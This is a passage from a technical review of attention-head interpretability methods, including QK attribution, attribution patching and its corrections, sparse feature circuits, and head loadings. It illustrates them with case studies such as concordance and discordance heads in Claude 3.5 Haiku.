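These experiments concern how the model uses the "correct answer" features. What activates them on 1945 is mostly unknown. They seem to depend on features that represent 1945 as the year the war ended, and on features for "end of World War 2" in the question. But reconstruction errors obscured the inputs from other tokens, so the trace ends before the step where the model would have to retrieve the date.

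### Matching on rhyme and on relevance

Induction heads in Haiku's early layers often match exact tokens, while those in the middle layers match looser properties. In one poem, Luger and colleagues saw a middle-layer head attend from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" hadn't appeared earlier, so this couldn't be ordinary induction.

The largest term in the score paired a query feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. In ordinary induction, the pair would be "the current token is X" and "the token after X". The OV side was the same as in ordinary induction and copied the token the head attended to, here a line break, so the rhyme affects only where the head attends. Other heads of this kind matched words across languages, opposites, "aunt" with "uncle", or the first items of two lists. The evidence in these cases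 is the attributions and attention patterns, without an intervention like the one on "Sally".

The head that selects multiple-choice answers is harder to describe. None of the texts where it attended most strongly was a multiple-choice question. PCA had separated the three behaviours of the line-width head, but for this head it showed one continuous cloud. Attributions on varied texts were more informative. The OV circuit always copied what was at the attended token. The QK circuit always seemed to pair a key feature for content the model had marked as relevant with a query feature for being about to produce such content. In the multiple-choice question, these features were "correct answer" and "about to answer". In other texts, they concerned the sentiment of a passage or which of two people was speaking.

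The features in these examples don't overlap, so the common pattern might exist only in the reader's description. To check, Luger and colleagues projected the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looked for other features whose projections point in a similar direction. The closest matches all marked some kind of relevant content. They were nearly orthogonal to each other before the projection, but the key matrix brings them together, which suggests that the head treats them as related. When the researchers repeated the check on the line-width head with a feature for years, the strongest matches were all about years.

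### A head that attends to the odd one out

The head that attended from "Ivory" to the word "a" attends mostly between places, people and teams, and more strongly when the two don't belong together. In one text it attended to the player Jason Kidd from the Knicks, a basketball team, but not from the Nets, the team he is best known for. In sentences the researchers wrote, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than to Modrić, who played there.

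They tested this on 185 sentences that listed five cities and claimed all were in one country, when one was not. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

Luger and colleagues used the QK circuit to explain this. They computed a query vector for each country and a key vector for each city, then subtracted the average query from each query and the average key from each key. A country's query had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with the keys of other cities. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions (cosine similarity +0.17), so the head reverses the relation. They call this same-set suppression.

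The head therefore attends to the foreign city because the decisive interactions, which are at the other four keys, reduce the attention those keys get. This is an example of the competition problem in a real model. Very little in the foreign city's own key matches the query, so a list of its top feature pairs could easily miss the reason for the choice.

On ordinary text, the head behaves less consistently. Some of its strongest examples aren't about places, and others have no odd one out. The text with "Ivory Coast" is about a trip to Zambia, and the largest term in the score paired an "Ivory Coast" feature in the query with a "Zambian" feature at "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With Zambia's capital, Lusaka, it was 0.10, and with the other 51 African countries the median was 0.27. So the head attends less when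 the country matches, but suppression doesn't explain why attention was three times as high with Ivory Coast as with the typical foreign country.

The only Zambian word earlier in the sentence was "chikumbuso", the name of a nonprofit organisation. The researchers searched for heads that attend from "a" to this word and found one in an earlier layer whose OV circuit writes the Zambian features that the later head's keys respond to. This is called K-composition, where one head's output feeds into another head's keys. They established the link by reading the two circuits. Removing the earlier head's output at "a" would test it more directly.

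### Rules for when a feature activates

QK attribution explains one score on one prompt. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, look for general rules instead. They trained a separate SAE on the output of each head in GPT-2 small and used an existing SAE for the residual stream. For an output feature with encoder weights $w$, a query feature $m$ and a key feature $n$, two numbers matter:

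$$\text{value score}(n) = w^\top W_V\, d_n, \qquad \text{attention score}(m, n) = d_m^\top W_{QK}\, d_n$$

The value score measures how much feature $n$ raises the output feature if the head attends to it. The attention score is the interaction from QK attribution without the activations.

If the attention and value scores are both high, they give a skip-gram rule, which predicts that the output feature will be active when $n$ occurs somewhere before $m$. For example, one first-layer feature is active at "then" when "If" occurs earlier. If the attention score is high but the value score is low or negative, they give an absence rule. The key draws attention away from other keys that would have activated the feature, so the feature is active only if that key is missing. Counting rules arise when many keys compete for attention and the outcome depends on how many there are of each kind.

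The residual SAE has 24,576 features, so there are about 600 million possible pairs of query and key features. Friedman and colleagues narrowed these down to 10,000 for each output feature by taking the 100 key features with the highest value scores and, for each of them, the 100 query features with the highest attention scores. They ranked the pairs either by their weights alone or by how sensitive the output feature was to each pair on a small set of texts. For most features, about 100 skip-gram rules were enough to predict fairly well when the feature would be active, although results were worse in later layers. That is a long description of one feature, but anyone can check it against a text.

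One example of an absence rule involves a first-layer feature that is active at "com" near the end of a web address. The query "com" has an attention score of 0.079 with "://", which has a value score of 0.119. Its attention score with "twitter" is higher, at 0.097, but the value score of "twitter" is −0.007. If "twitter" is in the text, it draws attention away from "://" and contributes almost nothing to the feature, so the feature is suppressed. DFA takes the attention pattern as given, so it would assign "twitter" a contribution near zero.

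Absence rules are easy to miss when one reads only the texts that activate a feature most, because a text with the distracting word activates it less and rarely makes the list. A reader would see only web addresses and conclude that the feature responds to web addresses, with no hint of an exception for Twitter. A language model that writes labels from the same texts would have the same difficulty.

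For many skip-gram rules, between 5% and 25% of the texts that fit the rule also contained a distractor, and activations were lower on those texts. To check that the distractor was responsible, Friedman and colleagues added one to four copies of the distracting word to the start of texts that activate a first-layer feature. The average activation fell further with each copy. It is less clear how common absence rules are, because the paper variously gives the share of features with a distractor as over a fourth, over a third and a majority. It also counts a feature if a suitable distractor exists among the SAE's features, even if the two rarely appear together in real text.

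The evaluation of skip-gram rules, like the reading of top examples, tends to miss exceptions. For each feature, Friedman and colleagues compared the texts that activated it most with random texts where it was inactive. Random texts seldom contain "://" followed by "com" and "twitter", so a rule that ignores the exception loses almost no points. The researchers say that their test favours rules that catch positive cases over rules that avoid false alarms.

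They found only a few counting rules. One first-layer feature tends to be more active when "games" has occurred several times. An attention sink lets a head count this way, even though its output is a weighted average. Suppose the first token, acting as the sink, and each "games" get the same score, and all other tokens get negligible ones. The total share of attention on "games" is then 1/2 with one occurrence, 2/3 with two and 3/4 with three, so the output grows with the count, but by smaller and smaller steps.

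All these rules assume the feature that attracts attention also supplies the content. They would not fit a head that attends to the previous token because of its position but copies whether that token was an adjective. The rules also use only one feature at each token, whereas the "Aunt Mary Sue" example needed at least two matches at once.

### Contrastive covariances

QK attribution and rule extraction both depend on an SAE, and inherit its errors. Other methods work with the queries, keys and weights directly. Lee and colleagues start from a property that might affect attention, such as whether a word belongs to the category that a question asks about. For many prompts, they pair the query $q$ with keys $k$ that match on this property and with keys that don't, and compare the average products:

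$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\left[q k^\top \mid \text{match}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[q k^\top \mid \text{no match}\right]$$

If the two sets of keys are otherwise alike, everything they share cancels, and $\Delta C$ contains only the interaction due to the property. A singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ then gives the query and key directions involved. The number of directions needed to account for 99% of the sum of its squared entries is an estimate of how many dimensions the head uses for the property.

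In small models trained on artificial data with two known properties, the method found the right number of dimensions when the head was large enough to represent both separately. Smaller heads compressed the properties into overlapping directions, and the estimates were wrong.

In Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, Lee and colleagues first studied heads that attend to the list items in a requested category. Each of five categories, such as fruits and vehicles, corresponded to a single dimension. They then swapped the category part of two items' keys, such as a fruit's and an animal's, and left the rest of each key unchanged. This moved much of the attention to the other item, far more than swapping a random part of the same size did. Some attention stayed on the original item, so the heads also use information outside these five dimensions.

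Another experiment used prompts that list which objects are in which boxes ("the jam is in box Z"), followed by a question about where one object is. A head can find the box by the object's place in the order or by its identity. The order took up two or three dimensions and the identity nine or ten. Swapping either part moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it.

One can use these directions to split a query into an order part, an identity part and a remainder, which splits every attention score in the same way. On one prompt, the order part favoured one wrong box and the identity part favoured another, but neither mistake was visible in the final attention pattern. The remainder shows how much of each score is unexplained. If the two sets of directions overlap, the share of the score assigned to each depends on which set one removes first.

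The method needs no SAE and no training, and subtracting the unmatched keys removes shared terms like the one in the example with A and B. But the researcher has to choose the contrast beforehand. For example, a researcher who studied the line-width head with line breaks in mind would not have thought to compare years.

### Singular vectors and attention-causal communication

The head's own weights offer a set of directions that requires no choice of contrast. The singular value decomposition of $W_{QK}$ turns the score into a short sum:

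$$W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top, \qquad s_{ij} = \sum_k \sigma_k \left(x_i^\top u_k\right)\left(v_k^\top x_j\right)$$

Each term depends on how strongly one direction is present in the query and another in the key. A head in GPT-2 small has at most 64 terms, compared with thousands of feature pairs. But any matrix can be decomposed this way, so the directions may have no special role in the model's computation.

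Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, give a reason to expect that a head's singular vectors often align with features. They trained a small model with known features and a head that had to attend when one particular feature was in the query and another was in the key. After training, the first pair of singular vectors matched these two features. Because the head has to produce a high score for this pair and low scores for all others, training moves its strongest directions toward the pair. They proved that the match is exact if the features are spread evenly in all directions. With features about as unevenly spread as those in GPT-2, the mean cosine similarity was still above 0.75.

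Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the evidence from real models is indirect. If singular vectors match features, a few terms should account for most of a head's preference for a token. The researchers tested this on indirect object identification, where a model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" with "Mary". In heads of Pythia-160M that earlier work linked to this task, one to four terms were typically enough to reach the full relative attention. This concentration in a few terms developed during training and disappeared when the researchers rotated the singular vectors at random, so it isn't just a result of a few large singular values. In some heads, the smallest singular values made the largest contributions.

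"Enough to reach" is a generous standard because terms can be negative. If three terms add up to the full amount, the others must sum to zero or less, but each can still be large. Singular vectors are also at right angles to each other, and there are no more of them than the head has dimensions. If a head responds to hundreds of features, as the answer-selection head may, some of those features have to share singular vectors.

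Franco and Crovella use the singular vectors to identify which earlier parts of the model caused a head to attend to a token. They define the cause as the smallest set of components and the smallest set of directions such that the head would not have attended to the token if those components had not written in those directions. Their original method estimated this with relative attention, which has the weakness of counting all competitors equally.

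ACC++, a method by Franco and colleagues, uses the actual attention weight. Each candidate, called a signal, pairs an earlier component with a singular direction. ACC++ scores the signals by their estimated effect on the weight after the softmax, then removes them one by one, highest score first, recalculating the weight each time until it falls below a threshold. Since the calculation includes all the competing keys, a contribution that raises every key's attention score equally gets no credit. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, ACC++ reduced the average trace from 205 components to 85, and from 639 connections to 154. In Gemma-2 2B, the number of connections fell from about 7,100 to 215.

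The signals have no names, so a language model proposed a description for each one from the texts where the signal was strongest, and a second model judged whether the description fitted. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the signals were interpretable, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, meaning only that their descriptions worked better than chance in a statistical test against random texts. Because the descriptions come from the texts where the signals were strongest, they can miss exceptions, as descriptions of SAE features can.

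Even so, the traces showed that head 9.9 of GPT-2 small attends to the correct name for different reasons in the two common versions of the task, which attention patterns could not show. When the correct name comes second in the opening clause, four earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 matches that mark. When it comes first, the match relies on more general cues about parallel structure.

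ACC++ needs only one run of the model because it calculates the effect of removing each signal at the head's input, without calculating how later layers would change. A signal can therefore be necessary for the head's attention without affecting the model's answer. Franco and colleagues separately removed groups of signals while the model ran, and this often changed its performance on the task. ACC++ also can't trace back through an MLP, so if an MLP wrote the signal, the explanation stops there. It also requires a threshold for when a head no longer counts as attending, which Franco and colleagues currently set by a rule of thumb for each model and dataset.

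## Following a layer's contribution to the response

Even when we can trace why a head attends to a token, the information it copies from that token may not affect the answer. After the layer adds its output to the residual stream, later layers can use that output, cancel it or leave it unused. The two main ways to estimate how much the output affects the logits are direct logit attribution, which skips the later layers, and gradient-based attribution, which replaces them with a linear approximation.

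### Direct logit attribution

At the last position, the final residual vector is the sum of the token's embedding and everything that heads and MLPs have written there. If we freeze the scale of the final normalisation, the logits are linear in this sum, so each component adds its own amount to the logit difference between "B" and "A":

$$\text{DLA}(c) = c^\top r, \qquad r = \frac{w}{\sigma} \odot \left(W_U[\text{B}] - W_U[\text{A}]\right)$$

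Here $c$ is the component's output with the mean of its entries subtracted, $W_U[\text{B}]$ is the unembedding vector for "B", $\sigma$ is the frozen scale, and $w$ contains the normalisation's learned weights, which multiply the vector entry by entry. *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) gives the version for a single answer, which subtracts the vocabulary's average unembedding vector instead of the one for "A".

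The same projection works for smaller pieces. A source token's share of what head $h$ adds is $A_{ij}^h (W_O^h W_V^h x_j)^\top r$, and a feature's share is $f_m\, d_m^\top r$. (If the SAE was trained before the output matrix, one first multiplies $d_m$ by that matrix.)

Chen and colleagues point out that direct logit attribution misses any influence that passes through later components. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit difference, which causes a later head to subtract 1.5. The method assigns 2 to the first head and −1.5 to the second. But removing the first head would also remove the second head's −1.5, so the logit difference would fall by only 0.5.

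The method also counts only what a component writes at the last position. In the World War II question, the "correct answer" features are active on the tokens of option B, so their direct contribution to the answer is zero. They affect the answer through the later heads that attend to those tokens.

Chen and colleagues include such indirect influence by starting from the direct contributions and passing each component's credit back to the earlier components that fed into it, through queries, keys, values and MLPs. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, their method gave the most credit to the correct name on 97% of prompts. The rules for dividing credit are partly a convention, and the paper compares six variants. Beyond the first step back, the method splits a head's credit among source tokens by attention weight alone, so a token with a large weight again gets a lot of credit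 even if its value is unimportant.

### Attribution patching

Gradient-based attribution keeps the later layers but treats them as linear. If $c$ is a head's output or a feature's activation, and $\tilde{c}$ is the value we would replace it with, then

$$\Delta = m(p) - m(p;\, c \leftarrow \tilde{c}) \;\approx\; (c - \tilde{c})^\top\, \nabla_c\, m$$

The gradient $\nabla_c\, m$ measures the change in the logit difference per unit change in $c$, for very small changes. Multiplying it by the actual change in $c$ estimates the causal contribution. For an SAE feature, the gradient is the residual stream's gradient projected onto the feature's direction, $\nabla_x m \cdot d_m$. Only the normalisation and the unembedding follow the last layer, so freezing the normalisation scale makes the gradient there equal to $r$, and the two methods agree when $\tilde{c}$ is zero.

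Nanda's *Attribution Patching* introduced this estimate as a faster substitute for activation patching, which reruns the model for every component it replaces with its value from another prompt. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all of them with two forward passes and one backward pass. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied the method to the connections between components and reported better circuits than the slower methods of the time had found.

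### Sparse feature circuits

A circuit made of heads and neurons inherits their polysemanticity. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from SAE features instead. They trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, then treated each feature and each reconstruction error as a component of the model.

In one task, the model had to continue "The athlete that the managers like" with "does" rather than "do". Marks and colleagues paired such prompts with versions whose subject had the other grammatical number, and estimated the effect of giving each feature its value from the other version. They kept the features whose effect exceeded a threshold. To estimate a connection from an upstream feature $u$ to a downstream feature $v$, they multiplied two gradients:

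$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\; \frac{\partial v}{\partial u}\; (\tilde{u} - u)$$

For features that also influence each other through intermediate components, they subtracted those routes so as not to count them twice.

Fewer than 100 features and error terms explained most of the model's performance on four agreement tasks, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. A circuit small enough to label by hand, with 86 nodes, recovered only 21% of the performance on agreement across a relative clause. This circuit suggested two routes to the verb. Some features detected the subject's number and directly promoted matching verbs. Others detected the end of the relative clause, where information about the subject's number moved before reaching the verb.

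Marks and colleagues also used the features to edit a classifier. It was meant to distinguish professors from nurses, but in its training data gender perfectly predicted profession. A person picked out the features that seemed irrelevant to the task, and after the researchers removed them, accuracy on balanced data rose from 62% to 88.5%.

Simple gradients gave accurate estimates for most features, but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Marks and colleagues therefore used integrated gradients, averaging the gradient over ten points between the original and replacement values. This takes more computation because it requires a gradient at every point.

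### Where the gradient is misleading

Attention causes particular trouble because of the softmax. With $g_j$ for the gradient of the output with respect to the attention weight $A_{ij}$, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, write the gradient with respect to an attention score as

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial s_{ij}} = A_{ij} \sum_{k \neq j} A_{ik}\, (g_j - g_k)$$

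If one key has nearly all the attention, every other weight $A_{ik}$ is close to zero, and so is the gradient. Suppose a head chooses between two keys and the first key's score is higher by 6, which gives it an attention weight of 0.9975. If a different prompt lowered that score by 8, the weight would fall to 0.12, a drop of 0.88, but the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.02. The softmax is saturated, meaning that it is nearly flat at the current scores, so the gradient there doesn't reflect the steep part further away.

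Kramár and colleagues avoid this by recomputing the softmax with the replaced query or key and using the gradient only from the attention weights onward. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes. They also found that the estimate can fail when a component's direct effect and its effect through later layers nearly cancel. If these are 1.0 and −0.9, the true total is 0.1, but a 10% error in the second can make the estimate 0.01. To address this, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer to zero, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. They still recommend testing the highest-ranked components with real patching.

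The score's gradient is also zero when the attended keys have similar values, since $g_j$ and $g_k$ are then equal. Suppose two keys each get half the attention and have the same value vector. Removing either score moves its weight to the other key, and the head's output stays the same. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. The zero gradient is correct for a change to one score, but removing both scores could change the answer. Their method, GIM, estimates the effect of changing several scores together by using a flatter softmax during the backward pass. Self-repair may well matter in questions like the one about World War II, where the relevant information can be spread over several tokens of an option.

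*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with coefficients that treat attention weights and normalisation scales as constants. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, on 100 indirect-object prompts, the correlation with activation patching rose from 0.006 to 0.956. But holding the attention weights constant leaves out every effect a component has on where later heads attend. The method would give the "correct answer" features no credit for attracting attention to option B, which seems to be their main role.

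### Correcting for curvature

The remaining error comes from curvature, the change in the gradient as one moves away from the original activation. With $\delta = \tilde{c} - c$, the change in output is

$$m(c + \delta) - m(c) = \delta^\top \nabla m + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta + \dots$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that the second term depends mostly on how the rest of the network responds. The curvature of the patched component itself had almost no correlation with it (0.04). They compute the second term with one extra backward pass and, for large changes, split $\delta$ into several steps and correct each one.

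They measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected in one step | Corrected in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect objects | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
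| Gemma-2 2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

In Pythia-410M, the single-step correction overshot and more than doubled the error. The factual prompts are the more serious problem, because even the five-step correction left errors of over 40% on them. Those experiments replaced a word with a random token, which may change the activations more than swapping one name for another does.

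In Zhang and Wang's comparison, GIM did significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. This isn't strong evidence against GIM, because they checked every method's estimates against the effects of patching one component at a time, and GIM estimates the effect of changing several together. A researcher has to decide which effect to estimate before choosing a method.

The size of the second term relative to the first can also help identify inaccurate estimates. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much.

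The newest refinement, from October 2026, corrects the estimates with real patching. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a single prompt, the errors for many components have the same sign. They patch a small sample, take the median error and shift all the unmeasured estimates by that amount. On neurons in Gemma-2 9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch the components with the largest estimates. Errors also recur across prompts for the same task, and corrections based on exact measurements from some prompts reduced the error in each attention head's estimated average effect on factual recall by 75% to 79% on new prompts.

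### Head loadings

A gradient gives a feature's total effect over all routes but does not show which heads carried it. Kamath and colleagues recover this information with head loadings, which they calculate separately for each connection between two features.

Take a source feature $n$ at position $j$ and a target feature $m$ at position $i$, one layer later. The source feature adds $f_n d_n$ to the residual vector at its position. Head $h$ multiplies this by its OV matrix and by its attention weight, so it delivers $A_{ij}^h\, f_n\, W_O^h W_V^h d_n$ to position $i$. The dot product with the target's direction $d_m$ measures how much of this points towards the target. Multiplying by the target's activation gives the head loading:

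$$\text{loading}_h = f_n(x_j)\; f_m(x_i)\; \left(d_m^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, d_n\right) A_{ij}^h$$

Suppose the two activations are 2 and 3, and three heads could carry the information:

| | OV match | Attention weight | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 2.40 |
| Head 2 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Head 3 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Head 1 accounts for 89% of the connection. Head 2 would convert the source feature into the target feature more effectively than head 1, but it hardly attends to the source token. The activations are the same for all three heads, so they affect the size of the connection but not each head's share of it.

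The formula resembles DFA, but it uses the target's decoder direction instead of its encoder weights. Kamath and colleagues regard the encoder only as a tool for finding which features are active. Like DFA, a head loading takes the attention weight as given, so they use loadings to find the heads that matter for a connection, and then QK attribution to explain why those heads attended where they did.

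### Why paths through several layers multiply

The formula works only when there is one attention layer between the two features. If there are more, information can pass through a head at each layer or skip it through the residual stream. With $H$ heads per layer and $L$ layers, there are $(H+1)^L$ routes. In a model with twelve heads per layer, like GPT-2 small, five layers give 371,293 routes, not counting the different tokens the information could pass through. Each route has its own product of OV matrices and attention weights.

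Kamath and colleagues had this problem with their earlier graphs, which used transcoder features and could connect features many layers apart. They solved it by putting features at every layer, so that each connection spans only one layer. Several heads in that layer can still share a connection, as in the table above, but a connection can no longer contain a chain of heads across layers. A long route is instead split into a series of short connections, each with its own loadings.

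Kamath and colleagues considered three kinds of features for following a layer's contribution to the response: multi-token transcoders, SAEs on attention outputs combined with transcoders for the MLPs, and SAEs on the residual stream. They chose residual-stream SAEs because, with the other two, errors accumulated from layer to layer until error terms dominated the results. With this choice, however, connections through MLPs are no longer linear. They use gradients for those connections, and the results may hold only for the prompt being studied.

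### "The color of a banana is yellow?"

Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" The model answered "Yes", and when they changed "yellow" to "red", it answered "No". They expected the model to work out that bananas are yellow and then compare this with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence that it did.

Tracing each answer backwards showed that "Yes" depended on "correct answer" features, which received input from a feature for plausible properties of things. "No" depended on features for false statements about equalities, which received input from a feature for discordant statements. The plausibility feature was active only in the yellow prompt, and the discordance feature only in the red one.

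One step further back, both features received strong input from the word "banana". The sources there were mostly generic features, such as one for nouns after descriptors, along with some features for bananas. These sources differed a little between the prompts, but the differences didn't seem to explain why they would lead to "plausible" in one case and "discordant" in the other.

The head loadings differed between the two prompts. One set of heads, which the researchers call concordance heads, carried the connection in the yellow prompt, and another set, the discordance heads, carried it in the red prompt. QK attribution showed that yellow features in the query combined with banana features in the key to raise the concordance heads' attention scores and lower those of the discordance heads. Red features had the opposite effect on both sets.

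The model seems to compare the colour with the banana in the QK circuits. The concordance heads attend from the colour to "banana" if the two fit together, and their OV circuits turn the information there into "plausible property". The discordance heads attend to the same word if the two clash, and turn similar information into "discordant statement".

The list of active features alone would have shown the conclusion and its source, but not how similar sources led to opposite conclusions. The attention patterns alone would have shown that different heads attend to "banana" in the two prompts, but not that one set of heads writes "plausible" and the other writes "discordant".

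To test this account, the researchers edited only the queries of these heads on the yellow prompt, weakening one "yellow" feature and adding one "red" feature. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", and the discordance heads attended more. The answer changed to "No" at moderate editing strengths. As in the "Aunt Sally" experiment, the edit could affect the answer only through the attention patterns.

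They also scaled the outputs of individual heads. Scaling a single concordance or discordance head was enough to flip the answer, and scaling several together strengthened the effect. Turning "No" into "Yes" through concordance heads took larger changes than turning "Yes" into "No" through discordance heads.

Kamath and colleagues suggest that more conditions must be met for the model to accept an answer than to reject one. Several concordance heads might each check a different aspect of a statement, while one clear mismatch is enough for rejection. Similarly, people can reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 because of its size, without doing the multiplication. This is plausible, but the asymmetry could also have a simpler cause. The concordance heads would need more scaling if they wrote shorter vectors, or if the model started out more confident in "No" than in "Yes", even if both kinds of head worked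 in the same way.

The same heads seem to check arithmetic. Haiku answers "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" if 6 replaces 5. The concordance heads attended more strongly from "23" to the second number when the sum was right, and the discordance heads did so when it was wrong. The important query features represented numbers 5 apart. These features matched "5" in the key for the concordance heads and "6" for the discordance heads. Again the researchers found no clear sign that the model first computed the sum. The model seems to have recognised that 18 and 23 are five apart and checked whether the second number fitted. The evidence for arithmetic is limited to attention patterns and attributions, without an intervention like the one on the banana prompt.

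Kamath and colleagues also checked the eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$, which do not depend on the SAEs. These tended to be positive for concordance heads and negative for discordance heads. Roughly, a matrix with positive eigenvalues gives a high score when the query and key vectors are similar, and one with negative eigenvalues does so when they point in opposite directions. This fits the idea that the heads compare properties in general, but Kamath and colleagues don't yet know which properties the heads can compare.

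### What lies outside the layer

Analysis of the layer with the concordance heads starts from the "banana" and "yellow" features in its input. It doesn't show which earlier layers produced those features or what else those layers computed. For instance, an earlier layer might have added the typical colour of a banana to the vector at "banana". The QK circuit would then be comparing two colours, which is much closer to what the researchers first expected. Recursive DFA can trace features further back, but only until it reaches an MLP.

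It is just as hard to judge from within a layer how later layers use its output. Zhang and Wang found that patching head 4.11 in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest effect on indirect object identification, but attribution patching ranked the head 27th and underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Their correction moved it up to 12th. They describe it as a duplicate-token head, while Kissane and colleagues took its SAE features as evidence that it attends to the previous token. Either way, the head would mainly provide information for later heads, so its direct logit attribution could be close to zero.

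Some of the contribution also lies in the error terms, which have a measurable effect but no interpretation. They cut short the trace in the World War II question, and they could also hide an explicit calculation of the banana's colour or of 18 + 5. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained, the errors made up only 1% to 15% of the variance, but deleting those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model on the agreement tasks. Deleting the errors in the attention and MLP outputs did less damage. They also found that error terms accounted for less of the total effect in circuits built with better SAEs, and suggest that this share could measure an SAE's quality.

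## Why a feature or pattern can accompany a response without causing it

Suppose two features in a layer always fire together with equal strength, but only the second affects the logit difference between two answers, which is twice that feature's activation. If both features have activations of 1, 2 and 3 on three prompts, the logit differences are 2, 4 and 6. Each feature correlates perfectly with the logit difference, but removing the first doesn't change it on any prompt, while removing the second brings it to zero.

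No analysis of these recorded numbers can determine how much each feature contributes to $m$, because $m = 2f_1$, $m = 2f_2$ and $m = f_1 + f_2$ all fit them equally well. Any number of further prompts of the same kind would not help. Finding out requires changing one feature without the other, or examining how the model computes $m$ from them.

### How this arises in a layer

Real features rarely have identical activations, but several ordinary situations come close.

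An earlier computation can drive both a feature and the answer along separate paths. Suppose an early layer detects that a prompt is in French. A head in the layer under study copies this information to the last position, where a "French text" feature becomes active, while MLPs elsewhere use the same information to produce a French word. The feature is then active whenever the answer is French, even if the model would answer in French without it. An attention pattern can accompany an answer in the same way, because a head computes its queries and keys from residual vectors that many other components also use.

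A feature can also carry information that later layers hardly use. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Decodability is Not Causality*, where they instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge factual statements incorrectly. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the residual stream whether a statement is true. They ranked SAE features by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

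Removing 16 features that ranked high on both the probe's list and the list of estimated effects on the answer flipped the model's answer on 13% of the statements, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's output more than removing the shared features did. Part of the difference in flipped answers is expected, because the researchers chose the shared features partly for their estimated effect on the answer. The difference was smaller when they selected features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half (12.2% against 8.5%).

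Attention heads can also accompany a response without causing it. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compares heads with recordings of human brain activity. A head's resemblance to the brain did not track how much the model's performance on a sequence-completion task depended on that head.

Another possibility is that the model has the same information in several places. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained an SAE on a late layer of GPT-2 small and found features that respond strongly when one particular name is the right answer in indirect object identification. Removing one of them lowered the logit difference by 0.7, from an average of about 3.7. But with fifteen such features removed at once, the right name still had the higher logit on 98% of prompts. The fifteen features accounted for only 31% of the variance in the activations, so the rest could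 contain other information about the name. These features affect the logits, but the model can usually choose the right answer without them.

Munigety also found that features that responded more selectively to one name tended to have less effect (a correlation of −0.56). When he reworded the prompts, the features still fired as before but their effects became much weaker, while head 9.9 kept nearly all of its effect. This is a small study by a single author, so the exact numbers may not hold up, but the weaker effects after rewording are a reason to retest a feature's effect on any new kind of prompt, even if the feature is active there.

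Finally, the prompts may vary too little. If every prompt is a question about which language people speak in some country, features for countries and features for languages are always active together, which hides their separate effects. Conversely, a feature that is equally active on every prompt has no correlation with the output, though removing it might change every answer.

### Why the two displays tend to agree

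An attention pattern and a list of active features agree partly by construction, so when both highlight the same token, a researcher has weaker evidence than two independent measurements would give. The SAE computes the features of a layer's output from sums weighted by the attention pattern, and every term in DFA by source token has an attention weight as a factor. A token with a large attention weight therefore tends to contribute a lot to whichever feature the researcher chooses.

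Suppose an attention head gives a weight of 0.9 to "1945" and divides the remaining 0.1 equally among nine other tokens. If the ten value vectors have projections of similar size onto a randomly chosen feature direction, "1945" supplies about 99.9% of the sum of the squared contributions, so even a meaningless direction would seem to get almost all of its input from the token that the heat map highlights.

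Disagreement between the displays is more informative than agreement. In the earlier example with two heads and three tokens, the connection with the largest attention weight lowered the feature's activation.

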